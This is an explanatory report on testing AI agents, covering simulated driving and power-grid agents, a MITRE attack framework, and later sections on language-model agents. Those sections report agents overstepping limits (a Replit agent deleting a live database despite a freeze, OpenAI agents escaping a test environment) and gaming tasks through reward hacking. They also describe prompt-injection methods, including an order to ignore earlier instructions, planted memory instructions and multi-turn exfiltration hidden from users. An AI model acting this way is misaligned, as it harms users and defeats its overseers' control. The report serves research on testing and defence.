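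The second problem is that many searches use failures from the training records as seeds and may simply return them. In one DonkeyCar search, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of recorded failures and only 3.8 were new. Ranking randomly generated starts by score, without seeds, found 12.2 new failures. Comparing raw failure counts would therefore have overstated how well the genetic search performed.

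Even the stricter count may include near-duplicates, because Xu and colleagues treat a start as new if any of its values differs from the recorded one after rounding to four decimal places. They therefore also grouped the failures by behaviour. DreamTest usually covered more groups than the other predictors, but its genetic search in DonkeyCar covered only 1.1 groups on average.

### Failures outside the tested settings

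Kang and colleagues did not include observation attacks in their comparison. They argue that attacks usually need access to the network's internals, which makes them slow and hard to transfer between agents, while fuzzers need little or no such access. This fairly describes gradient attacks on a proprietary agent, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because the attackers that toppled ANYmal and the simulated athletes learned by trial and error, without that access. Fuzzers are also not always faster. A one-step gradient attack adds only a little computation to each step, whereas MDPFuzz's novelty signal took over nine minutes per test on the humanoid.

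A better reason to prefer fuzzing is that its failures are easier to interpret. If the sensor readings were accurate and a competent agent could have passed the test, the agent made a mistake. When an agent fails under attack, the tester still has to determine whether a real sensor could produce the same error in the readings.

That advantage holds only for situations that the test can create, and most published tests use very simple ones. In a review of research on testing reinforcement learning agents, whose counts Lin and colleagues reproduce, twelve papers used Cart Pole, eight used Mountain Car and seven used Lunar Lander, while only four used CARLA. The other environments that appeared in at least three papers were small games, grid worlds and simulated robots. This research is therefore much more informative about how to search a handful of starting values than about how agents fail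 in use.

CARLA has many more settings, but a fuzzer can vary only the settings on its list. The list Kang and colleagues used includes rain and the positions of other cars, but not a dirty lens or a wrong speed reading. A fuzzer that changed only the traffic could run for weeks without revealing the sensitivity to false readings that Fan and colleagues found in their driving agents.

The list also sets where other vehicles start, but not whether their drivers mean harm. To expose the imitation network's tendency to accelerate towards a braking vehicle, Kuutti and colleagues needed a lead car that learned from each run. A tester can add such a car to the settings that a fuzzer mutates, which turns the fuzzer into a search for hostile behaviour. Adding an error in the speed reading turns it into an observation attack.

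Faults are harder to find when the simulator leaves out the conditions that cause them. Every TOCABI controller trained with ordinary random variation fell on a soft gym mat. If the simulator made all ground rigid, a fuzzer could not have found those falls by changing the ground's shape, however long it ran.

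## Power grids and decision support: testing before deployment

Developers test power grid agents in simulators because tests on a live grid could cause a blackout. A grid agent depends on hundreds of readings from distant equipment. It can fail because a reading is wrong or because it misjudges a correctly reported emergency.

### Relieving an overloaded line

A power line heats up as it carries more current. If it gets too hot, it sags, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then flows through the remaining lines and may overload them too. Suppose three identical lines together carry 300 megawatts (MW) into a city, and each has a limit of 120 MW. If one line fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each. If they also disconnect, the city loses its supply.

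Congestion management is the task of preventing power lines from overloading. Operators can change how much each power station produces or use switches in substations to reroute power. An action that relieves one line can overload another far away, and the number of possible combinations is enormous, so researchers train reinforcement learning agents to recommend or carry out these actions.

### False readings in Grid2Op

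In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested reinforcement learning agents in Grid2Op, a public simulator of power grids. All their tests used false inputs.

Three "perturbation agents" produced the false readings. The first makes random changes to represent natural disturbances. The second uses gradients to find changes that affect the agent's decision, as the attacks on Atari agents did. The third uses reinforcement learning to learn which changes do harm, like the attacker that toppled ANYmal.

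Tjhay and colleagues assumed three kinds of "natural" disturbance rather than deriving them from measured errors: noise from a lognormal distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest; readings of zero; and 30-minute averages in place of current values. They took their 10% limit on perturbations from earlier work. All three disturbances resemble problems that occur in real data, but an operator can't tell from the results how often the agent would fail in service.

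A reading that is 10% too low can hide an overload. On a line with a limit of 120 MW, the load can reach 133 MW before the agent detects one. Averaging can also hide an overload when the load is rising. If the load rises by 2 MW every five minutes, the average of the last six readings is 5 MW below the current load.

A real control room might catch some of these errors. The power flowing into a substation has to match the power flowing out, so software can often reject a single bad reading before anyone acts on it. A test that directly changes the agent's input bypasses this check, much as the frame-by-frame count of missed stop signs left out the car's tracker.

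### Robustness and resilience

Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness by how stable the agent's behaviour is and how much reward it loses under perturbation, and resilience by how well it recovers after its performance drops.

A small example shows why a tester might want both. Let rₜ be the reward at step t in an undisturbed run and r′ₜ the reward at the same step with false readings. A simple measure of the damage is

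L = Σ (rₜ − r′ₜ).

Suppose one agent loses 6 points at each of three steps and then returns to normal. Another loses 2 points at each of nine steps and is still losing 2 points when the run ends. Both have L = 18, but only the first has recovered, so the second would do worse over a longer run.

Stability is harder to interpret, because a changed action may be harmless and the original action may have been poor. A grid agent that never does anything would be perfectly stable. The agent therefore also has to perform adequately in the undisturbed run, for example by getting through the week without a blackout.

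### Outages that really happen

Some grid benchmarks include an opponent that disconnects lines, so the agent's readings reflect a real emergency. In the largest grid in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can disconnect up to three lines per five-minute step, with at most one in each of three areas. Each test episode lasts a simulated week.

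*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that faced unannounced outages in a 2026 challenge and completed 189 of 208 new scenarios (91%). The result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the controller relies mainly on optimization and short simulations of what will happen next, and its learned parts made no detectable difference.

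Part of this test was unrealistic, even though the readings were truthful. Under the challenge's rules, the opponent cancels an attack in any region where one of the lines it could target is already disconnected. The controller could therefore reduce the number of attacks by keeping a line out of service. A storm can still damage a region where a line is already disconnected, so some of the controller's success may not carry over to a real grid. The controller also ignored unannounced outages when it simulated the future, a weakness that a test with false readings would not have been designed to find.

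Testers could focus on the weeks when an agent is most likely to fail, as Uesato and colleagues did with starting poses. AI4REALNET (2026), the research project behind the Grid2Op study, is developing a separate tool to predict agent failures.

### An attack framework for decision support

MITRE, a non-profit organization that does research for the US government, has developed a way to look for weak points in an agent before deployment. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) tests it on agents that play CyberStrike, a simple game about breaking into a computer network, and not on a system that anyone uses to make decisions.

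The agent controls four hackers and has to reach a target among eight enemy machines. Some machines defend others. If a hacker attacks a defended machine, the defender strikes back and the hacker is out for the rest of the game. One hacker can eavesdrop to learn safely which machines defend which. The agent observes 100 numbers, of which 64 describe what it knows about these defensive links and the rest describe the hackers and machines. It trains until it wins 90% of games at the final level of difficulty.

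Bissey and colleagues tested trained agents as follows:

1. Play the game and record 10,000 observations, forcing a random action 5% of the time to reach some unusual positions.
2. Alter one number in an observation with the fast gradient method, aiming to make the agent choose a particular action.
3. If the agent's action changes, play the game to the end without attacking again.
4. Compare the result with a game in which there was no attack.

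The last step is the control that some driving studies lacked. It also distinguishes a changed action from harm. Bissey and colleagues measured harm mainly by how many enemy machines survived.

For one DQN agent, eight of the ten most damaging numbers to alter described links between machines. The most damaging one showed that machine 3 defends machine 2. If the attack hides this link, the agent may send a hacker against machine 2 too early and lose the hacker.

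Attacks on this number did the most harm at around steps 10 and 15, but they tended to help the agent in the first two steps. This is probably because the agent starts the game without knowing any links, so an attack that marks this link as known would give it correct information early. An average over the whole game would hide this difference.

Bissey and colleagues also mapped the network's internal activity and found that attacks succeeded more often in positions unlike most of those they had recorded. They suggest that the agent had trained less in such positions. If so, it might play them badly even with correct information, which a tester could check by starting games from those positions without an attack.

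### Attacks computed on another agent

An attacker may not have a copy of the agent, so Bissey and colleagues also computed attacks on one agent and used them against others. They compared two DQN agents and three trained with A2C.

The first DQN agent had trained on games in which the chance of a successful hack varied, and the second on games without that variation. Attacks computed on the agent itself made the first choose the action the attacker intended 45.8% of the time, and the second 2.3% of the time. Attacks computed on any other agent never made either one choose the intended action. With only one agent of each kind, the cause of the difference between them is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a result for one agent holds for another trained by the same method.

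Attacks on the A2C agents, by contrast, rarely produced the intended action, and those computed on another agent worked about as often as those computed on the agent itself. Using the agent's own gradient therefore seems to have added little. Random changes to the same numbers might have worked just as well, and testing this would show whether these agents are vulnerable specifically to a skilled attacker or to bad data in general.

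### When an attack counts as realistic

The framework has three rough criteria for a realistic attack:

- The false observation has to be a possible state of the environment.
- The attack should change only a small, known part of the observation, so that it could represent an inaccurate or broken sensor.
- Changes that would seriously affect an expert's decision should be rare within an episode.

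Bissey and colleagues met the last two conditions by changing one number once per game. The first condition excludes impossible values, but it doesn't require the observation to fit what the agent saw earlier. An attack can therefore make a link that the agent has already discovered appear unknown again. A person or program that kept a record of earlier observations would detect the change.

None of the criteria involves a probability, and neither do the limits on the ANYmal attack. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) has the same limitation. It attacks an agent that regulates voltage on a local grid with 20 solar installations, and sets the size of the attack at 0.1 to avoid unrealistic states. That figure is a judgement, because there are no measured errors to compare it with.

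### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with accidental errors and deliberate attacks separately. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may use backups or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorized people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake.

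Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise distinguish the unintentional causes in paragraph 4 from the intentional ones in paragraph 5. This differs from the distinction between false and truthful inputs, as some examples from a power grid show:

| Cause | False reading | Real change to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A meter breaks (paragraph 4) | A storm brings down a line (paragraph 4) |
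| Deliberate act | Someone falsifies a meter's data (paragraph 5) | Someone cuts a line to exploit a weakness in the agent (arguably paragraph 5) |

To test for both a storm, which paragraph 4 covers, and a broken meter, a developer would need to use real outages as well as false readings.

Article 15 does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticizes the definition of robustness and the related provisions as too vague. Tjhay and colleagues developed their measures partly to fill this gap.

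As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this list covers critical infrastructure. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

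Whether a grid agent is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends on its role. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk if their failure could endanger people. The 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimization, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that switches lines by itself would probably qualify as high-risk, because a mistake could cause a blackout. An agent that only advises an operator is a less clear case, because the operator can reject bad advice.

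The amendments also treat a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, official text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The developer still has to meet the duty on errors and faults separately.

### Can one test replace the other?

If no combination of false readings within 10% can cause a blackout, then accidental errors within 10% can't either. But an attack test normally shows only that certain attacks failed. In the voltage-control study, an attack with several gradient steps reduced the agent's reward nearly twice as much as a one-step attack. Missing data can also exceed the 10% limit, since replacing a real reading with zero is a 100% error.

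Passing random tests is even weaker evidence that an agent can withstand an attacker. ANYmal, for example, withstood random pushes but failed against pushes chosen by an attacker. Neither test shows whether the agent chooses well after a line has actually failed.

Published guidance differs on how much attacks matter when they are unlikely. In its example of a system that detects railway tracks, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) lets the developer argue that attacks are irrelevant to this use, subject to approval by a team of experts, and sets a separate goal for difficult operating conditions. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that adversarial examples generally reveal weaknesses in a model that matter beyond attacks.

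CyberStrike offers a way to tell when an attack has revealed a functional fault. Once the agent has taken over a machine, it no longer matters which other machines that machine defends. Bissey and colleagues call a false reading of such a link benign because an expert would ignore it. Suppose the false reading changes the agent's move, and the altered observation matches a position that could really occur. The best move is the same in both positions. If there is only one best move, the agent must choose wrongly in at least one of them even when its information is correct, which is a functional fault.

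The argument fails if several moves are equally good, so the tester should play both positions to the end with true readings. It also doesn't apply when the false reading hides something important. An agent that attacks machine 2 because it can't see the defender may have made a reasonable decision given the information it had.

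## Software agents: incident records compared with attack tests

Language models can also work as agents. A software agent reads a request and then calls *tools*, which are programs that search the web, edit files, send email or run commands. It reads each result before choosing its next step. The comparison includes these agents because developers train the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning. Unlike a lander or a walking robot, which observes a fixed list of readings, a software agent observes text of almost any kind. It receives both instructions and information as text. The harm it can do depends largely on its passwords and permissions.

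### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can exploit this mixture of instructions and information through *prompt injection*. In indirect prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls agent hijacking, the attacker puts malicious instructions into data the agent may read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user.

Prompt injection only partly resembles a false altimeter reading. The malicious email really is in the inbox and the agent reads it correctly, much as the camera correctly recorded the patterns printed on stop signs. Only the email's apparent authority is false. Testers also set the attack budget differently, by limiting where the attacker can write, because changes to text can't be measured in grey levels as changes to an image can.

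*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test suite for these attacks. In one test, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and the text of one review is an instruction to book an appointment. The attacker can change the review's text but not the reviewer's name or rating. The agent fails if it books the appointment and passes if it answers the question without booking. The test is valid because a competent agent can ignore the instruction.

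The suite pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 tests. Thirty of the instructions tell the agent to do something directly harmful, such as unlocking the user's front door. The other 32 tell it to steal data, and the agent fails those tests only if it both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. A control run matters less here than for the lander, because an agent looking up a dentist is unlikely to unlock a door without an attacker's instruction.

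An agent could hardly fail some of the draft tests. About 30% of the generated instructions left out a detail the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. The agent would have had to stop and ask for it, which would have looked like resistance to the attack. Zhan and colleagues added the missing details by hand.

GPT-4, a leading model at the time, followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of tests, and in 47% when the instruction began with an order to ignore everything before it. The same addition lowered Claude 2's rate from 11% to 3%, so the same wording can have opposite effects on different models.

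Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are still vulnerable. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, March 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Attackers compromised every model at least once.

### A registry of incidents

Attack suites show what an attacker could do, while incident reports give some idea of what has gone wrong in use. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, research papers, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidate reports and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that established the event.

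They labelled each record for whether anyone suffered real harm and, separately, for how the event became public. Two events from 2025 that news reports might both call incidents show why they used separate labels. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it, but there was no documented harm to a customer.

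The table gives counts for the whole registry and for the subset in which a generative AI system, such as a language model, took the action itself.

| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative AI took the action | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
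| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent. Every InjecAgent test depends on an attacker's instruction, so none covers the 92 failures that happened without one. These failures include destructive commands and posts nobody had asked the agent to publish.

The tests also cover only three of the registry's twelve deployment surfaces, which are the kinds of system where a failure can occur. Kumar and colleagues matched 434 tests to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents, 186 to coding agents and none to the other nine surfaces, which include consumer chatbots, plug-ins, memory stores and groups of agents working together. Since each user request appears in 62 tests, the three covered surfaces have only seven, seven and three requests respectively. Adding more attacker instructions would make the suite larger without covering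 another surface.

The figure of 92 overstates the gap for software agents. Only the narrower group of 38 were failures of generative systems, and 34 of those involved real harm. In ten of the other 54, no agent took the action. The remaining 44 apparently involved physical machines that don't use generative AI, and InjecAgent was never meant to test those.

The gap is still large in the narrower group, where 34 of the 81 harmful events (about 42%) had no attacker. Another 44 involved an attack in actual use, but the registry also counts malicious plug-ins, ordinary software vulnerabilities and deliberate misuse as attacks. InjecAgent tests only indirect prompt injection, so it represents at most some of those 44. Kumar and colleagues do not sort the records by training method, and some of the systems may not have been trained with reinforcement learning.

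### What the registry cannot show

The registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many attacks they resisted. Suppose an agent is attacked in one task in 10,000 and fails in 10% of those cases, and that it also fails without an attacker in one task in 100,000. The two kinds of failure would then be equally common and could appear in the registry in similar numbers, even though an attack makes failure 10,000 times as likely.

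The counts also depend on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the narrower group. Excluding that site's records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Searches in English may have missed events elsewhere.

This selection could favour either kind of failure. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities and publish them, which adds many demonstrations to the registry. But users quickly notice a deleted database, whereas a successful injection may leave no visible sign. Participants in the Gray Swan contest had to hijack an agent and hide the hijacking from its user. If real attackers can do the same, the registry will be missing some of their successful attacks.

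The labels have weaknesses too. One person assigned or settled them, and a second checked every record with the first person's labels in view, so Kumar and colleagues do not report how often two independent people would agree. They marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 records. They work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents and could benefit from a finding that existing tests leave a gap. They acknowledge this conflict of interest, and readers can check individual records against their sources.

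A looser collection suggests that many small failures never reach a registry of this kind. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model classified the reports, labelling 622 as destructive actions and rating about 79% as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the events. Failure rates can't be calculated from these reports either, since people seldom post about tasks that went well.

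### Attacks through memory and conversation

InjecAgent puts the attack in one tool result and checks only the agent's next one or two actions. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files, install plug-ins and keep a memory between sessions. They ran it with eleven language models, on isolated computers with real files and tools.

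They first generated 742 harmless conversations, such as a request to find out why a server is slow. They then altered these to produce 1,512 risky tests. Just over half used established tricks, including role play and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The rest used three methods designed for agents:

- splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several turns
- planting instructions in a file, plug-in or memory that the agent will later trust
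- hiding a dangerous step in routine work, or making a vague request that the agent may interpret destructively

Each model attempted each risky test three times. On average, the established tricks caused the intended harm at least once in 22.9% of tests, and the methods designed for agents did so in 47.4%. The two groups contain different tests, so the increase comes from the whole change in design rather than any single trick. For GPT-5.4, the most resistant model overall, the rates were 4.2% and 15.2%.

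The repeated runs also help separate bad luck from a lasting weakness. Qwen3.5-35B, the least resistant model, failed about 61% of individual runs against the newer methods. If every test had been equally hard, it would have failed all three runs on about 23% of tests and passed all three on about 6%. It actually failed all three on 44% and passed all three on 22%. Its failures therefore clustered in particular tests, as one would expect if specific faults caused many of them.

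Ma and colleagues judged both what the agent did and what it told the user. In one test, the agent received pieces of a script over three turns and ran the assembled program on the fifth. Ten of the eleven models complied. The agent told the user only that it had submitted diagnostics, but the program had sent passwords to an outside server. A check based only on the reply would have passed the run.

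Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the oracle, classifying whether the harm had occurred in each run. Its verdict differed from a human judge's in only seven of 200 sampled runs. The same model also wrote the attacks, so the tests may reflect the kinds of attack it tends to write.

Attack success depended heavily on the route. Content in a single tool result caused the intended harm in 13.6% of tests, compared with 40.9% for a single user message and 51.3% for attacks spread over several turns. InjecAgent uses only the first route. But an outsider can usually write a web page but not the user's messages, so the higher figures partly describe a malicious or deceived user, which is a different threat from a stranger's email.

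The harmless conversations served as a partial control. Most models completed more than 90% of them, and GPT-5.4 completed 85%, so broken tasks don't explain the failures. However, Ma and colleagues scored the harmless runs for usefulness and the risky runs for security. Their results therefore don't show how often the agents would have caused harm without an attack.

That missing figure matters most for vague requests. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to clean up a workspace, which an agent may take as permission to delete important files. The request contains no malicious instruction and an ordinary user could easily make it, so a test that uses it is a functional test, even though it is part of a security suite.

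Another of their attacks exposed a failure that could also happen without an attacker. A user asked the agent to read a previous administrator's handbook and remember its conventions, one of which was to include complete connection details and settings in documentation. All eleven models stored this advice, and when the user later asked for a guide for a new colleague, all eleven copied passwords into it. A careless administrator could have written the same handbook with no bad intent.

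### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Some tests check whether the agent breaks rules to finish its work even without malicious input. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score through a loophole without doing the task properly. An agent that does this can earn a high reward while committing a functional fault, like the car that arrives sooner by running stop signs.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100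 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A model with a low average can still cheat often in one scenario. If it cheated in a fifth of its runs in that scenario and never in the other 24, its average would also be 0.8%. A developer whose product closely resembled that scenario would need to see its result separately.

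Gray Swan also tests prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia's models were also among the worst for cheating. Google's results were more mixed, since another Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The injection and cheating figures come from different models, so they can't show whether an agent that resists injection also works honestly.

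The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested whether models would cheat without being prompted to. It counted as cheating any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. A language model reviewed the runs and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimums. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated. When testers later asked the models about the cheating, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

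Cheating can also spread through inputs that nobody falsified. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work and learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

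The first figure is a failure rate without any bad example, and the second shows how strongly one input can change behaviour. The effect also lasted into a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An attacker could plant such an example, but Vaid's agents also produced them unaided. A tester who used only planted examples would find that agents are sensitive to them, but would miss that the most likely source is the agents themselves.

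### Would an attack test have found these failures?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking for information to help them with a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the break-in as a prominent case of reward hacking.

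InjecAgent would probably not have revealed this behaviour. Its oracle counts a failure only if the agent carries out the planted instruction, and its short tasks give an agent little reason to look for a way around the rules. A broader oracle has a better chance, such as that of Ma and colleagues, who also scored each run for any unsafe action, whether or not it was the intended one. They scored all eleven models this way. In their detailed breakdown of four, about 14% of the cases without the intended harm still had a noticeable security problem.

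An attack test could have exposed part of the problem by showing that the agents were able to get out. In 68.8% of the relevant ASEval tests, the newer attacks led agents to leave their permitted part of the file system at least once. A developer can learn from such a result that the barriers are weak, but not whether an agent would cross them without encouragement. Testing that requires a long and difficult task, a score worth improving and no planted instruction. The British cybersecurity tests came much closer to those conditions.

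Ordinary evaluations have already exposed related behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests of what models can do. Across the whole collection, 25 incidents combined elements of overreach and deception. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

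The Replit agent's deletion of a database raises a similar difficulty. A tester could hide an order to delete the database in a file and see whether the agent obeys. A refusal would show that the agent resists a stranger's order, but not whether it would delete the database by mistake while trying to finish a task. To test for that mistake, the tester would have to give the agent an ordinary coding job, a clear freeze on changes and a tempting reason to break the freeze.

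Both tests could still lead to the same repair. If the agent obeys the hidden order, the developer learns that it can delete live data without anyone's approval. Requiring a person to approve each deletion would block the attack and could also prevent the accident, though it would not improve the agent's judgement.

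## How the overlap between failure sets is measured

The measured overlap between two testing methods' failures depends on what the tester counts as a match. For example, an attack and an accident can have the same remedy, such as requiring approval for deletions, even when the two sets of results have no runs in common.

### Three measures

Let A and B be the failures that two methods find among N test cases, and let |A| be the number of failures in A. *Intersection over union* divides the failures that both methods found by those that at least one found:

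IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0, when the two methods find no failures in common, to 1, when they find exactly the same ones. It is hard to interpret when one set is much larger than the other. In the BipedalWalker tests by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes and SeqDivFuzz found 97. Even if MDPFuzz had found all 97 of SeqDivFuzz's crashes, the IoU would have been only 0.8%.

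The share of one set contained in the other avoids this problem:

share of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

In the same imaginary case, MDPFuzz would find 100% of SeqDivFuzz's crashes, and SeqDivFuzz would find 0.8% of MDPFuzz's. A tester deciding whether to drop method A needs to know the share of A's failures that method B also finds, because A adds little if B finds nearly all of them.

A method that makes the agent fail in 90% of cases will contain about 90% of any other set just by chance. *Lift* corrects for this by dividing the observed share by the share expected at random:

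lift = (|A ∩ B| / |A|) / (|B| / N).

A lift of 1 means the number of shared failures is what chance would produce, and a lift of 2 means it is twice that. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures to compare two attacks on teams of language models. In one comparison, 72.5% of the failures from one attack also occurred under the other, but the share expected by chance was 60.7%, so the lift was only 1.19.

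### Many failures from a few faults

Suppose an agent fails from 10,000 starting conditions, and two methods each find 300 of them at random. Each start found by one method has a 3% chance of being found by the other, so about 9 starts appear in both sets. The union then contains about 591 starts, and the IoU is about 1.5%, even though all 10,000 failures may come from a single fault that both methods have found.

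If two methods each find 300 failures and 9 are common to both, they overlap on about 1.5% of the distinct failures found. The overlap is low because there are so many failures to find, not because the methods differ. Ecologists estimate an animal population from the number of animals they catch twice, and the same calculation gives 300 × 300 / 9 = 10,000 failures in total. Two runs of a single method with different random seeds would also overlap by about 1.5%, so a method's overlap with itself is a useful baseline for its overlap with another method.

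Lift depends on which cases the tester includes in N. In this example, the lift is 1 if N includes only the 10,000 failing starts. If those are 1% of a million possible starts and N includes them all, the lift is 100, mostly because both methods report only failures. Small counts also make lift imprecise. Chance alone would usually produce between 4 and 15 shared starts here, or a lift between about 0.4 and 1.7.

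Grouping the failures by fault can greatly change the measured overlap. Suppose four faults cause 6,000, 3,000, 900 and 100 of the failures, and each method still finds 300 failures.

| Where the two methods find failures | Shared starts | IoU by start | Faults found | IoU by fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sample all the failing starts | 9 | 1.5% | 4 and 4 | 100% |
| One samples only the largest fault, the other samples everything | 9 | 1.5% | 1 and 4 | 25% |
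| One samples only the largest fault, the other only the second largest | 0 | 0% | 1 and 1 | 0% |

Even the smallest fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 300 random failures. An IoU of 1.5% by start can therefore occur both when the two methods find the same faults and when one method misses three of them.

The near-zero overlap between the starts that different fuzzing tools found is just as ambiguous. A start in BipedalWalker is a list of 15 continuous values, so two tools that alter such lists independently will hardly ever produce identical ones, even if they expose the same weakness.

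The number of kinds of crash that each tool found doesn't determine the overlap either. In BipedalWalker, random testing found an average of 15.8 kinds and MDPFuzz found 13.0. If random testing also found all of MDPFuzz's kinds, the IoU by kind would be about 82%, and if it found none of them, the IoU would be zero. To measure the overlap, a tester has to pool the crashes from every tool, group them once and see which tools contributed to each group.

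The measured overlap also depends on how fine the groups are. Any two tools agree completely if every fall belongs to one group, and on almost nothing if every path is its own group. Kang and colleagues chose the number of groups using a score for how well separated they are, with a 20% improvement as the threshold. A different threshold could change the overlap, so reporting it at several levels of grouping is useful.

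### Safe sets for five ways of testing a car

Starting conditions are a better basis for comparison when the tester can run both methods across the whole range of them. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, using a simulated car that follows fixed rules instead of a learned policy. The comparison needs only the outcome of each run, so it would work the same way for a reinforcement learning agent.

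Another car starts up to 50 m ahead, in the same lane or a neighbouring one, and then does one of five things:

- keeps its lane and speed
- brakes to a stop
- cuts in from the neighbouring lane and brakes
- predicts the tested car's path and tries to get close to it
- follows a neural network trained to cause rear-end collisions

For each behaviour, Weng and colleagues estimated the *safe set*, the starting states from which the tested car avoids a collision. They divided the possible states into cells, ran the car from randomly chosen cells and removed the cells that led to a crash. They stopped once 917 runs in a row had stayed within the remaining set. If at least 1% of runs from that set left it, the chance of such a streak would be at most 0.99⁹¹⁷, or about one in 10,000.

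For a car that can change lanes, the IoU between safe sets was highest (0.988) for the lead car that keeps its speed and the one that brakes, and lowest (0.574) for the cut-in and the neural network.

These figures make the tests look more alike than they are. If two tests each cause failures from 1% of states and have no failing states in common, their safe sets still have an IoU of 0.98. For the pair at 0.574, the published figures imply that the cut-in caused failures from about 17% of all states, the neural network from 41%, and both from 10%. The IoU of the failing sets is therefore only about 0.20. About 58% of the cut-in's failing states were also in the network's set, compared with 41% expected by chance, a lift of 1.4.

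In the other 42% of the starting states where the cut-in routine made the tested car fail, the car was safe against the neural network, even though the network had the higher failure rate. In one such case, the lead car started 10 m ahead in the next lane and was travelling 15 m/s faster. The neural network cut in and braked too early to cause a collision, so the tested car could stop. The cut-in routine waited longer, and the cars collided.

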